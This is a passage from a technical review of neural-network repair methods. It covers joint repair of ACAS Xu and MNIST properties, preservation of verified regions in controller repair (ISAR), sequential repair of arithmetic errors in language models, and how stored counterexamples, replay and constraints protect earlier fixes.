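We can check whether properties contradict each other without using the network. They do if they apply to the same input but their output sets have no point in common. In ACAS Xu, properties 1 and 2 apply to the same inputs, but they don't contradict each other, because a score of 0 for clear of conflict and 1 for every turn satisfies both. Checking only pairs of properties can miss a contradiction, because three output sets can overlap in pairs and still share no point.

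Two properties can contradict each other even if a jointly repaired network passes every listed counterexample. When they require incompatible outputs in the same input region, their counterexamples may still lie at slightly different inputs. A flexible network can then pass the whole list by changing its output very steeply between those inputs, but the verifier will keep finding new violations.

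Proving that a network is too small to satisfy all the properties is rarely practical. Instead, one can train a larger network on the same specification and retrain the smaller one from different initial weights. If the larger network succeeds, the properties are compatible. If the smaller one also succeeds, its size was not the problem. Repeated failures of the smaller network suggest that it is too small but do not prove it, because every attempt may have got stuck for the same reason.

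### Evidence from joint repair

In one of their ACAS Xu tests, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues combined properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 into a single specification. The network was the one for a previous advisory of weak left and the longest time to loss of vertical separation. None of the four tools they compared repaired it. Three reached the three-hour time limit: SpecRepair, Goldberger and colleagues' method, and nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. The fourth, DL2, which adds logical constraints to the training loss, finished but failed.

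The combined case may have failed just because it included property 8, which no tool repaired even on its own. That is a simpler explanation than interference among the five properties. SpecRepair and nRepair both repaired property 2 on this network when it was the only requirement. The timeout also doesn't show whether verification was slow, retraining was slow, or the repair was oscillating endlessly.

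Yang and colleagues had more success with the same network. For each property, their method computes the exact region of inputs that violate it. The loss adds up the distances from the resulting unsafe outputs to the safe ones, over all properties. The method recomputes every region after each round of retraining, so if a round breaks a property that used to hold, the violation enters the loss in the next round. The loop stops successfully only when every property holds at once.

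Repairing this network for all the properties that apply to it took 3,635 seconds, about an hour. These appear to be the same five properties that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues combined. If so, a network of this size can satisfy all five together, and the earlier failures were due to the repair method or the time limit.

Yang and colleagues repaired all 35 ACAS Xu networks in which they found violations. Average agreement with the original networks on 5,000 test inputs was 99.74%, and the lowest was 98.66%. ART, which uses looser approximations, repaired 33 networks with an average agreement of 94.87%, and a refined version of ART repaired all 35 with an average of 96.23%. These results are good evidence that joint repair can preserve properties that already hold. They are weaker evidence about repairing several violations together, because only the weak-left network above appears with two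 different violated properties in the list of cases that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested separately.

Digit recognition provides a better test of many simultaneous repairs. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues took 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image gave one property, which required the network to keep the correct label when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. SpecRepair repaired all 100 properties separately, all ten groups of ten, and three of the four groups of 25. The network's accuracy was 97.8% before repair. Median accuracy afterwards was 96.0% for single images, 93.1% for groups of ten and 93.5% for groups of 25, so accuracy fell further when properties were repaired together, but the loss was no larger for groups of 25 than for groups of ten.

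nRepair repaired 84 of the images separately but none of the groups. That contrast is less striking than it seems. A group fails if it contains even one of the 16 images that nRepair could not repair alone, and if those 16 were spread at random, only one or two of the ten groups would be likely to avoid them all. The result is therefore compatible with no interference between the properties. SpecRepair's successes are more informative, since they show that it could satisfy ten properties of this kind at once.

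Yang and colleagues also repaired networks that steer a simulated rocket towards a landing on a barge. One property forbids certain commands that would tip the rocket further to the right when it already leans that way, and the other does the same for the left. The two properties cover separate sets of inputs, so they cannot contradict each other, but both depend on the same weights. Retraining starts simulated landings from states in the violated regions and penalises unsafe commands. The researchers repaired three networks five times each, and all 15 attempts succeeded within two to six rounds. Performance, measured by average reward, rose in 11 attempts and fell in four, by 16.5% in the worst case.

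If repairs to the two rocket properties undid each other, they therefore did so only briefly. Yang and colleagues show the network's range of outputs after each of three rounds for one of the 15 repairs, but they combine the two properties in a single picture. Neither they nor Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report each property's margin after every round, so it is unknown whether repairing one property broke the other.

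## How often do repairs break behaviour that was already correct?

To count what a repair has broken, researchers must check which properties held before it and whether those properties still hold afterwards. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) did this for two small networks that steer simulated vehicles. In a longer journal article in 2025, Lu and colleagues compared their method with five others.

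The article slightly overstates the case when it presents preservation as a problem that no earlier work on repairing such controllers had addressed. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry had already described an algorithm that repairs a controller at one known counterexample without losing safety on a separate set of states, although the algorithm requires a special network structure called a two-level lattice.

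### Repair with preservation

A controller reads the vehicle's state and chooses an action, and the vehicle moves to its next state. The properties concern whole runs, so the input is a starting state and the output is the path that follows. In one task, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The margin is the smallest distance to either limit during the run. In the other task, mountain car, a car has 110 seconds to reach a hilltop and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The margin is the farthest the car gets past the goal line during the run.

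Lu and colleagues divided the starting states into small rectangular regions, 2,000 for the underwater vehicle and 900 for the car. Each region gives one property, which holds if every start in the region succeeds. A region counts as verified if the tool Verisig proves its property, and as failed if at least one of 100 random starts in it fails. The remaining regions, with neither a proof nor a sampled failure, are undecided. Verisig is not a complete verifier, so it can fail to prove a property that holds.

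With $V$ as the set of verified regions and $F$ as the set of failed ones, the problem is to find new weights $\theta'$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta'} \; \#\{S \in F : \text{all 100 samples in } S \text{ succeed}\} \quad \text{subject to every } S \in V \text{ staying verified}.$$

A solution always exists because the unrepaired network already meets the constraint, whereas one may not exist if a repair must fix every failure. Undecided regions are neither protected nor repaired.

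### How the algorithm protects verified regions

The algorithm is called ISAR, for Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair. Simulated annealing is a random search that keeps changes that improve a score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. ISAR works as follows:

1. Verisig checks every region, and a simulator runs the controller from 100 random starts in each. The verified regions form the protected set.
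2. The algorithm picks the failed region with the highest average margin, since that one should be easiest to repair.
3. It adds a small amount of random noise to all the weights and recomputes the score.
4. It rejects the change if any sample from a protected region now has a negative margin. Otherwise it applies the usual annealing rule.
5. After 100 attempts, it runs the samples from all the failed regions again. Any region whose samples now all succeed joins the protected set, and the algorithm returns to step 2.
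6. When no failed regions remain or progress stalls, Verisig checks every region again.

The score to maximise is

$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{target}} m(s,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{protected}} \log m(s,\theta),$$

where $m$ is the margin, $K$ is the 100 samples per region, $L$ is the number of protected regions and $\lambda$ is a weighting, set to 1 in the experiments. The first term rewards progress in the region under repair. The second is a log barrier, which falls steeply as a protected margin approaches zero.

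Both papers print the probability of accepting a worse score as $\exp(-\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the new score minus the old one and $\tau$ is the temperature. The sign is wrong for a maximisation. A worse score makes $\Delta$ negative, so the printed value exceeds 1 and the search would accept every worse change. The correct rule is

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \exp(\Delta/\tau) \quad \text{for } \Delta < 0.$$

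At the initial temperature of 1, this accepts a drop of 0.5 about 61% of the time. The temperature falls by 5% after each attempt, so after 50 attempts it accepts the same drop less than 1% of the time. The error does not affect the protection in step 4, which applies regardless of the annealing rule's result.

That rejection step probably provides most of the protection. A negative margin has no logarithm, so Lu and colleagues substitute a floor value, for which they suggest −1,000. The underwater vehicle starts with 141 protected regions, which give 14,100 protected samples. If one sample fails, the barrier lowers the score by only about 1,000/14,100, or 0.07, so a slightly larger gain in the target region's average margin would outweigh the failure.

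During the loop, this protection relies on samples. Verisig took an average of 360 seconds per region for the underwater vehicle and 1,975 for the car, so checking every region once takes about 200 and 490 processor-hours, which is impractical after each random change. A protected region could therefore stay correct on all 100 samples and still lose its proof, or contain a new failure between them. Only the final check would reveal this, and ISAR has no automatic remedy if it does. Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or a different $\lambda$, but they never needed to in either task. They observed preservation in their experiments and confirmed it by proof at the end, but the algorithm does not guarantee it in advance.

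### What the repairs broke

Lu and colleagues tested two altered versions of ISAR. One removes the barrier and the rejection step. The other keeps both but replaces annealing with gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the score uphill.

| Task and method | Verified regions lost | Failed regions repaired | Verified / undecided / failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before repair | | | 141 / 963 / 896 |
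| ISAR | 0 | 730 (81.4%) | 173 / 1,661 / 166 |
| Without protection | 9 (6.4%) | 730 (81.4%) | 132 / 1,702 / 166 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 141 / 963 / 896 |
| Mountain car, before repair | | | 366 / 11 / 523 |
| ISAR | 0 | 123 (23.5%) | 469 / 21 / 410 |
| Without protection | 29 (7.9%) | 189 (36.1%) | 485 / 52 / 363 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 366 / 11 / 523 |

A lost region is one that Verisig no longer proves, whether or not it contains a failure. For the underwater vehicle, 896 regions failed before the repair and 166 failed afterwards. The 730 repaired regions account for the whole difference, so no region began to fail. The nine lost regions all became undecided, which is not evidence of a regression.

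For the car, by contrast, repairing 189 of the 523 failed regions should have left 334, but 363 failed afterwards, so 29 regions that had shown no failures now had one. Only 11 regions were undecided before the repair, so at least 18 of the 29 were full regressions, in which a region that had been proved correct now had a real counterexample. Probably all 29 were, because 29 is also the number of lost regions.

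By the same arithmetic, ISAR's repair of 123 regions on the car should leave 400 failures, but the table gives 410. This may be a misprint, or ten of the eleven undecided regions may have begun to fail. ISAR would not have prevented that because it protects only verified or repaired regions.

Most of the underwater vehicle's repaired regions have no proof either. ISAR repaired 730 regions, but the number of verified regions rose by only 32. The others passed 100 samples. If 1% of the starting states in a region fail, 100 fresh random samples will miss all of them about 37% of the time. Passing the same samples that guided the repair is even weaker evidence. The car's repairs have better support, with 103 more verified regions.

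Protection did not reduce the number of regions repaired for the underwater vehicle, but it left 66 more regions unrepaired for the car. The car's controller also finished with more verified regions without protection, 485 against 469, even though 29 previously verified regions lost their guarantee. Unprotected repair is therefore better if only the number of proofs matters, but Lu and colleagues object that losing a guarantee introduces new and untested behaviour, which matters most when people already rely on the affected regions. Protection also makes repair slower. Excluding verification, ISAR ran for 1,560 seconds on the underwater vehicle and 360 on the car, compared with 27 and 15 seconds without protection.

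Gradient ascent found no change that kept every protected sample successful with any of three step sizes, so it changed nothing and lost no protected samples. Lu and colleagues attribute this failure to an uneven score with many local optima. Some protected samples may also have been so close to failing that even a small step in the wrong direction would break them.

### Methods that do not aim to preserve

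The five other methods in the journal article have no mechanism for protecting verified regions. Two of them, STLGym and F-MDP, retrain the controller by trial and error, using the margin as the reward. Lu and colleagues ran each with three learning algorithms. On the underwater vehicle, two of these algorithms, A2C and PPO, repaired between 69.5% and 81.3% of the failed regions, but some previously verified regions could no longer be verified. These were the regions furthest from the failures. All the training runs started from failed states, so the controller got no training in the regions it lost.

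A third algorithm, SAC, barely changed the underwater vehicle's controller. It repaired 23.9% of the car's failed regions with STLGym and 27.3% with F-MDP, which is similar to ISAR or slightly better. But Lu and colleagues report that this broke 89.1% of the verified regions, or about 326 of 366.

Two more methods train the controller to imitate a planner's successful runs. One adjusts only the last layer, and the other adjusts every layer while trying to keep the weight changes small. Neither lost a verified region on the underwater vehicle, though both repaired fewer regions than ISAR. On the car, they repaired 4.8% and 6.7% of the failed regions and lost 89.1% and 91.3% of the verified ones.

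The training data probably explains much of the difference between the tasks. For the underwater vehicle, the planner succeeded from 471 failed starts, which gave 14,130 training examples. For the car, it succeeded from 2 of 8,173, which gave 220 examples. The 90% loss therefore shows what can happen when someone retrains a controller on two runs, and is a poor estimate of the damage from an ordinary repair.

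The last method, shielding, leaves the network unchanged and overrides its actions when it predicts a violation. Prediction errors made 4.9% of previously successful starts fail on the underwater vehicle and 41.8% on the car. The car figure is hard to trust because the article reports 827 successful starts out of 9,000, ten from each region, but the 366 verified regions alone should have supplied 3,660 successful starts.

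### Sequential repair in language models

Verifiers cannot handle today's large language models, so researchers test repairs to these models with lists of questions. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repaired five recurring errors, one after another, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have about 8 billion weights. Each error involved a type of arithmetic word problem that the model often got wrong, such as finding an average after dropping the lowest score. Another language model wrote 100 variants of each type.

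RESCUE searches for a small set of rows in the model's weight matrices that it can switch off to correct the errors without spoiling answers that were already right. It then trains only those rows. Liu and colleagues started each repair from the model produced by the previous one, and tested the model on all five sets of questions after every repair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type, in order of repair.

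| Model and time of test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after that type's own repair | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 76 |
| Qwen, after all five repairs | 99 | 99 | 89 | 91 | 76 |
| Llama, after that type's own repair | 95 | 87 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama, after all five repairs | 91 | 79 | 94 | 99 | 100 |

No earlier repair lost more than 8 percentage points, which is 8 of the 100 questions in its set. The first four repairs on Qwen had left 384 correct answers, and at least 12 of these were wrong by the end. On Llama, at least 18 of 381 were wrong. The true numbers may be higher, because questions that later repairs fixed can offset questions that they broke. No repair followed the fifth, so its scores provide no evidence about retention.

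These accuracies were measured on finite lists of questions, so they don't prove that the behaviour is correct in general. They also cover each whole set, including the 80% of questions that Liu and colleagues used for training. The paper calls them "ablation" accuracies, meaning that they were measured with the selected rows switched off. In a separate experiment on single repairs, switching off the selected rows in Qwen raised accuracy on the dropped-lowest average from 4% to 94% for the original questions, but only from 3% to 16% for reworded versions with the same numbers and logic. A model can therefore retain a fix on the listed questions without having one for the general type of problem.

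The baselines come from other experiments in the paper, so they don't show how much an ordinary method would have forgotten over the same sequence. They include randomly chosen rows, a version of RESCUE without its reinforcement learning and pruning stages, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. In a single repair of mixed errors, LoRA reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics, from 73% to 50%, while RESCUE raised it to 77%. On Qwen, LoRA raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, and RESCUE to 91%.

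After five successive repairs, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test separate from the repaired questions, was still 75%, while Llama's had fallen from 48% to 42%.

### Why there is no general rate

Averaging these results would not give a useful estimate of how often repairs cause regressions. The imitation methods lost no verified regions in one control task and about 90% in the other, so the task and the training data matter at least as much as the choice of method. The measures also differ, since Lu and colleagues count regions that lost a proof and Liu and colleagues count answers to questions.

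Even within one task, the rate depends on the size of the regions. If a small cluster of new failures fell inside one of the car's 366 verified regions, 0.3% of them would no longer be verified. If the regions were ten times as large, the same cluster would affect about one in 37, or 2.7%, even though the controller behaved identically. The rate also covers only regions that were initially verified. For the underwater vehicle, that was 141 of 2,000 regions, so its rate describes only 7% of the starting states.

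Lu and colleagues report one repaired controller for each method and task. Annealing and reinforcement learning both depend on chance, so repeated runs might have lost more regions or fewer. ISAR lost no regions in two runs, which is encouraging but does not rule out occasional losses on other controllers or with other random changes.

Both control tasks also vary only two numbers in the starting state, which keeps the number of regions manageable. Checking one region for the underwater vehicle took 360 seconds on average. At that rate, it would take about 280 processor-years to check 24 million regions once, which is the number of points Boetius and colleagues compared on ACAS Xu.

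## What do keeping and replaying past counterexamples guarantee?

The most direct way to protect an old fix is to keep the input that exposed the violation and require every later round of retraining to get it right too. If every round meets this requirement, no stored counterexample can fail again. This guarantee covers only the stored inputs, and it doesn't apply to many methods that store counterexamples, because of how they use them.

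### The loop that keeps everything

Goldberger and colleagues describe the loop for a network $N$ and one property. It starts with a list $S$ that contains a known counterexample. Whenever the verifier finds another, the algorithm adds it to $S$ and computes the smallest change to $N$ that makes the property hold at every point in $S$. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property.

Each round discards the previous repair, keeps only the list of counterexamples, and looks for a single modification to the original network that handles the whole list.

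Boetius and colleagues give a more general form. With counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ found so far, the next round solves

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x_i, \theta) \ge 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The performance measure $J$ can be the training loss or the distance from the original weights. Using the distance gives Goldberger and colleagues' version. When there are several properties, the verifier checks each one separately, and each adds its own constraints. The constraint from a counterexample to property 2 therefore stays in force while later rounds repair property 8. Enforcing these constraints during training is a separate problem.

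### Why a stored counterexample cannot return

Let $A_N$ be the set of weights that pass the first $N$ counterexamples:

$$A_N = \{\theta : m(x_i, \theta) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N\}.$$

The next counterexample adds one condition and removes none, so

$$A_{N+1} = A_N \cap \{\theta : m(x_{N+1}, \theta) \ge 0\} \subseteq A_N.$$

Solving a round means finding weights in its set. Weights in $A_{N+1}$ are also in $A_N$, $A_{N-1}$ and so on back to $A_1$, so they satisfy the constraints from every counterexample found so far. This holds for any network and any training method. The weights can violate old constraints during training, as long as they satisfy all the constraints when the round ends.

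If the verifier returns an input that is already on the list, the last round of retraining did not fix every listed counterexample. Weights that satisfy the whole property give correct outputs on any list of counterexamples, so the list never rules out a correct repair. If $A_N$ is empty, no weights for this architecture satisfy the property, although proving this is usually impractical for a deep network.

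A loop that trains only on the newest counterexample has no such protection. Its acceptable weights in round $N$ are $B_N = \{\theta : m(x_N, \theta) \ge 0\}$, and there is no reason for $B_{N+1}$ to lie inside $B_N$. In the earlier two-weight example, the old requirement was $w_1 \ge 1$ and the new one $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge 1$. Starting from (1, 0), where the old repair ended, the two loops give different results:

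| Constraints in the new round | Weights afterwards | Distance moved | Old margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New counterexample only | (0.04, 1.28) | 1.6 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Both counterexamples | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the old constraint makes the move 25% longer, but the repair then finishes in one round instead of alternating indefinitely. If two requirements are incompatible, keeping both leaves the second round with no solution, which at least reveals the conflict.

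### What the guarantee leaves out

Passing every stored counterexample still doesn't prove the property, and a violation can begin right next to a stored point whose margin is zero.

The list also has no entries for a property that never failed. Suppose the verifier proves property 3 at the start and the loop then repairs property 2. A round can satisfy every stored constraint and still break property 3, because none of the constraints concern it. The verifier therefore has to check the old properties again, and only then can a new failure enter the list. (ISAR's protected samples fill part of this gap, since they come from regions that already held.)

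The guarantee also assumes that training succeeds in every round, which it may not. Boetius and colleagues repaired a small network that predicts whether two moving particles will collide. Of 100 repairs, 88 to 90 succeeded, depending on how they searched for counterexamples. In some cases, retraining could remove the counterexamples found by one search method but not those found by another.

Retraining can fail even when a repair exists, as an experiment on database indexes shows. The experiment used 100 linear models that predict a number's position in a sorted list, and required their predictions to be within 100 places of the correct position. Because the models are linear with one input, checking the two ends of each interval is enough, and a standard solver can find the best repair whenever one exists. The solver produced 72 models that met the requirement, including any that already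 did. SpecRepair's retraining produced only 58, so at least 14 models had a solution that it did not reach. The experiment's limit of two rounds for SpecRepair may explain some of the shortfall.

A longer list also makes each round slower. To solve a round exactly, Goldberger and colleagues restrict the change to one layer and copy the relevant calculation for every point on the list. They then give all the copies to a verifier as one large network, and verification time can grow exponentially with the size of that network. If only the output layer changes and the aim is to minimise the largest change in any weight, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

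Goldberger and colleagues tried the full loop on one ACAS Xu network and stopped it after several days, while it was verifying the network after the third modification. The modifications were small, changing one weight in each of the first two rounds and two in the third. The list of counterexamples was still short, so its length was not the obstacle. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, which they suggest may explain why the violation was hard to correct.

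The smallest change that satisfies a list of counterexamples can only stay the same or grow as the list gets longer, because each round leaves a smaller set of weights to choose from. Goldberger and colleagues' watermark experiments show how large this growth can be. For each row of the table, they removed a number of watermarks from the digit classifier at once and minimized the largest change in any output weight.

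| Watermarks removed | Average size of largest weight change | Average accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 59% |
| 25 | 1.86 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.18 | 5.1% |

At 25 watermarks, the classifier met every constraint but did no better than guessing among the ten digits. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on what the repair minimises. If it minimises the largest change to any weight, all the other weights can change by as much without increasing that maximum. When Goldberger and colleagues minimised the sum of the changes instead, removing five watermarks left an average accuracy of 86%.

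### Does the loop always end?

Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for linear models and for single ReLU or sigmoid neurons with linear properties on bounded input sets, if the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also construct examples where the loop never ends when the input set is unbounded or the verifier can return any violation. They leave open whether the loop always ends for ordinary neural networks with bounded input sets, such as ACAS Xu.

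The proof for linear models combines the nested sets with the fact that a margin linear in the input reaches its lowest value over a box at a corner. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, so once all of them are on the list, the verifier can only return a corner that the network already passes. The worst margin is then at least zero, and the property holds. In a deep network, the worst input can be anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change, so the possible counterexamples are not limited to a finite set that the loop could exhaust.

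Their example with an unbounded input set shows that a loop can keep all its old fixes and still never reach a solution. The network has one weight, $\theta$, and two outputs, $\text{ReLU}(-\theta)$ and $\text{ReLU}(\theta - x)$, which must add up to at least 1 for every real number $x$. Setting $\theta = -1$ achieves this, but retraining minimizes the performance measure $\text{ReLU}(-\theta)$, which is lowest when $\theta$ is zero or positive. Starting at $\theta = 0$, the verifier can return $x = 0$, and retraining moves $\theta$ to 1. The next counterexample can be $x = 1$, which moves $\theta$ to 2, and so on. Every stored counterexample continues to pass while $\theta$ moves further from the solution.

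If the loop ends, it has found the best repair as measured by $J$, because the final weights are the best of all those that pass the list, and every set of weights that satisfies the full property also passes the list. If training finds only a local minimum in each round, the result is only locally best.

In practice, returning the worst violation can be a disadvantage. With a three-hour limit, Boetius and colleagues repaired all 34 of their ACAS Xu networks using a verifier that stopped at the first violation, but only about 82% using one that returned the worst. Finding the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer, which usually increased the total time.

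### Replay trades the guarantee for a fixed cost

Replay limits the cost of a long list by training on a sample of it at each step, usually together with the newest counterexamples. Suppose there are 1,000 stored points and each step uses 50, drawn afresh at random. A given point has a 5% chance of being in any one batch. The probability that it is absent from ten successive steps is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

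On average, about 600 of the 1,000 points therefore contribute nothing to the last ten steps before training stops. An old violation can return in that time, because a single step in the wrong direction can undo a repair that left a margin of zero.

Replay is most likely to miss the kinds of violation that have few examples in the list. If a kind has 20 stored examples, the chance that none of them appears in ten steps is about 1 in 30,000. The chance is about 8% with five examples and 60% with one. A violation may have few examples because it occupies a small region that the search seldom finds, but it can be just as dangerous as a common one.

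Over many steps, random sampling gives each point the same average influence as training on the full list, but a point can go many steps without being drawn. Going through the list in a shuffled order, and reshuffling after each pass, limits these gaps without extra computation. Each point appears once in each 20-step pass and is never absent for more than 38 steps in a row. With random sampling, a given point has about a 14% chance of missing any particular run of 38 steps. Neither method ensures that every point passes when training stops.

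Many training losses also count only the amount by which a point fails, such as $\max(0, -m)$. A point that currently passes then has no effect on the weights, even when it is in the batch, so replay with this kind of loss repairs regressions only after they happen. Requiring a small positive margin makes the loss respond earlier but imposes a stricter constraint.

If storage is limited, the loop eventually has to delete some counterexamples. Each deletion removes a constraint on the weights, so more weights become acceptable. The retrained network can then fail again on a deleted counterexample, even if every round satisfies all the constraints that remain.

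Replay can also mean training on examples of behaviour that should stay the same. The network's output on these examples should match a recorded answer, whereas its output on a stored violation must differ from the original network's and can be anything in the permitted output set. The examples to preserve can come from the original training data, the unrepaired network's outputs at random inputs, or the record of an earlier proof.

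Examples of good behaviour help protect accuracy and can cover properties that have never failed, but they are a poor substitute for stored violations. Testing on ordinary digits, for example, would have shown little sign that one of Goldberger and colleagues' modifications had erased most of the watermarks.

### Counterexamples as training data

Many systems store counterexamples by adding them to the training data, without requiring the network to pass every one. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin do this in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), for networks that rate how appropriate eight household tasks are for a robot. The 28 inputs include the number of people in the room and the distance to the nearest child. One property requires that no task be rated lower than mopping the floor when a child is within 0.6 metres. Another compares two situations, and requires that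 mopping be rated no higher with a person within 0.6 metres than in any situation with an animal that close.

In each round, a verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, the method calculates the nearest output that satisfies the property and adds the input with this corrected output to the training data. It also makes 20 noisy copies and keeps those whose outputs satisfy the property. Training then starts again from random weights, so any information about earlier violations comes only from the training data.

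Zavatteri and colleagues tested five network shapes with three learning rates for each property, and all 30 runs ended with a proof. The child property took 16 to 65 rounds and barely affected accuracy. The animal property took 2 to 136 rounds. The table gives five of its 15 runs, all of which started with a test loss of about 0.06.

| Hidden layers × neurons, learning rate | Rounds | Examples added | Final test loss |
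|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8, 0.01 | 2 | 74 | 0.066 |
| 6 × 9, 0.001 | 11 | 9,948 | 0.078 |
| 10 × 10, 0.0001 | 62 | 29,342 | 0.105 |
| 7 × 8, 0.001 | 97 | 97,192 | 0.113 |
| 6 × 9, 0.0001 | 136 | 118,480 | 0.161 |

In the longest run, the added examples outnumbered the 8,840 original training examples by about 13 to 1, so the original task accounted for only a small share of the training loss. That may explain why the test loss rose so much, but the number of added examples cannot be the whole reason, because one run for the child property added 20,826 examples and still finished with a loss of 0.067. When a property is hard for a network to satisfy, that difficulty may also both increase the number of rounds needed and reduce accuracy.

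The longest run took over 14 hours, and more than 99% of that was training. It averaged about 375 seconds of training per round. Three other networks with the same learning rate satisfied the animal property within eight rounds and averaged 67 to 74 seconds of training per round.

Adding a counterexample to the data does not ensure that the next network passes it. Training minimises the average error over all the examples, so it can leave a small error on any one of them. But the nearest permitted output lies on the edge of the permitted set, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction violates the property. For the animal property, the correction makes the two mopping ratings equal, so the random noise in the noisy copies should break the property about half the time. In one run, most rounds added close to half of the 2,100 possible examples (between 1,064 and 1,132).

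Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, because results from learning theory imply that a finite number of examples is enough. This plausibly explains their success, but it doesn't settle the question that Boetius and colleagues left open. Such learning-theory results usually concern the average error on examples drawn from a fixed distribution, and a verifier's counterexamples don't come from one. A network can also have a tiny average error and still violate the property somewhere.

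Boetius and colleagues' database experiments also included Ouroboros, a tool that adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the linear model. Even with five rounds allowed, Ouroboros produced only 30 models out of 100 that met the requirement, while SpecRepair produced 58 and the exact solver 72. When the permitted error was 150 places instead of 100, the figures were 77, 94 and 97. So how a method uses its stored counterexamples can greatly affect how often repair succeeds, even for a model with one input.

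### Monotonic networks

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) trains networks whose output should never fall when a certain input rises. For example, a predicted house price should not go down because the house has more rooms. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that breaks this rule. In each round, a solver starts from every training example and searches for the worst violations above and below it, changing only the inputs the rule covers. The next round trains on these counterexamples as additional data.

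The correct outputs at these new inputs are unknown, so for numerical predictions the method uses the average of the network's outputs at the training example and its two counterexamples. For classification, it copies the label of the training example.

This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average, but some usually remained. It also improved accuracy in several cases. For example, on Boston house prices with a rule about crime rates, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66. The guarantee that the rule holds comes from a separate step when the network is used. A solver finds the network's highest output among all inputs that the rule ranks no higher than the given one, and returns that value. This makes the corrected function monotonic regardless of what the network has learned or forgotten, although each prediction can take a few seconds longer.

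The main description of the training method doesn't specify whether counterexamples from earlier rounds stay in the data. This may matter less than usual, because each round searches again from the same training examples. If an old violation returns near one of them, the search can find it again even if the earlier counterexample was discarded.

### Neural Lyapunov control

Counterexamples also accumulate in methods that train a controller together with a proof that it is stable. The proof is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling as the system moves. If these conditions hold throughout a suitable region, the system reaches the goal from any starting point in that region. Neural Lyapunov methods use a network as this function, and a single state that breaks one of the conditions invalidates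 the proof.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), a solver searches for such states and adds them to the training set. The loss directly measures how far the conditions are from holding, so these states need no labels, whereas the robot and house-price methods have to invent a correct output. When the solver establishes that no violating state exists, that result proves the conditions hold.

Dai, Landry and colleagues keep two growing sets of counterexamples in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). One holds states where the Lyapunov function is not positive enough, and the other holds states where it doesn't fall fast enough. Their solver finds the worst violation of each condition and collects other counterexamples along the way. The training loss combines the violations over both sets.

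Later methods mainly change how they find counterexamples. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a training set that starts empty and fills with states found by a gradient search that needs little computation, leaving the more demanding verification until after training. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a second network learns to generate likely counterexamples, which are also added to the training data. *PolarNet* (2026) mentions methods that instead build their training sets from the region where the current controller already works and a band around it. This is closer to replaying behaviour that should be kept, and it lets the working region expand gradually.

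### Does the stored set make a measurable difference?

Goldberger, Boetius, Zavatteri and their colleagues all keep earlier counterexamples, but none report running the same loop without them. Their results show that loops that keep counterexamples can succeed, but not how many regressions this prevented.

Dai and colleagues come closest to a comparison by describing a second approach that works without a growing set of counterexamples. It finds the worst violation of the current networks and reduces it directly by gradient descent. An old violation can return, but the search will find it again if it becomes the worst one. Because this approach also uses a different loss, comparing the two approaches' results would not isolate the effect of storage. A direct test would run the same loop from the same initial weights, with and without the stored set, and count how many old counterexamples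 fail after each round.

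## What changes when past counterexamples become constraints instead of loss terms?

A stored counterexample stays fixed only if the network still passes it after every round of retraining. Training minimises a single number, so the usual approach multiplies each violation by a penalty weight and adds it to the loss. An improvement elsewhere can then outweigh a violation on an old counterexample. Suppose the penalty weight on an old counterexample is 1, and a change to the network lowers the task loss by 0.5 but also lowers the old margin from 0 to −0.3. Training favours the change because the total loss falls by 0.2. A constraint requiring the margin to stay at or above 0 would rule out the change, however much it lowered the task loss.

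### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a network has one weight $\theta$ and a task loss of $\theta^2/2$, and a counterexample requires $\theta \ge 3$. If this requirement is a constraint, the best weight is 3 and the task loss is 4.5.

A linear penalty adds $\mu \max(0, 3 - \theta)$ to the loss, which puts the minimum at $\theta = \min(\mu, 3)$. A quadratic penalty adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\max(0, 3 - \theta)^2$ and puts it at $\theta = 3\mu/(1+\mu)$.

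| Penalty weight $\mu$ | Result with linear penalty | Result with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 2.997 |

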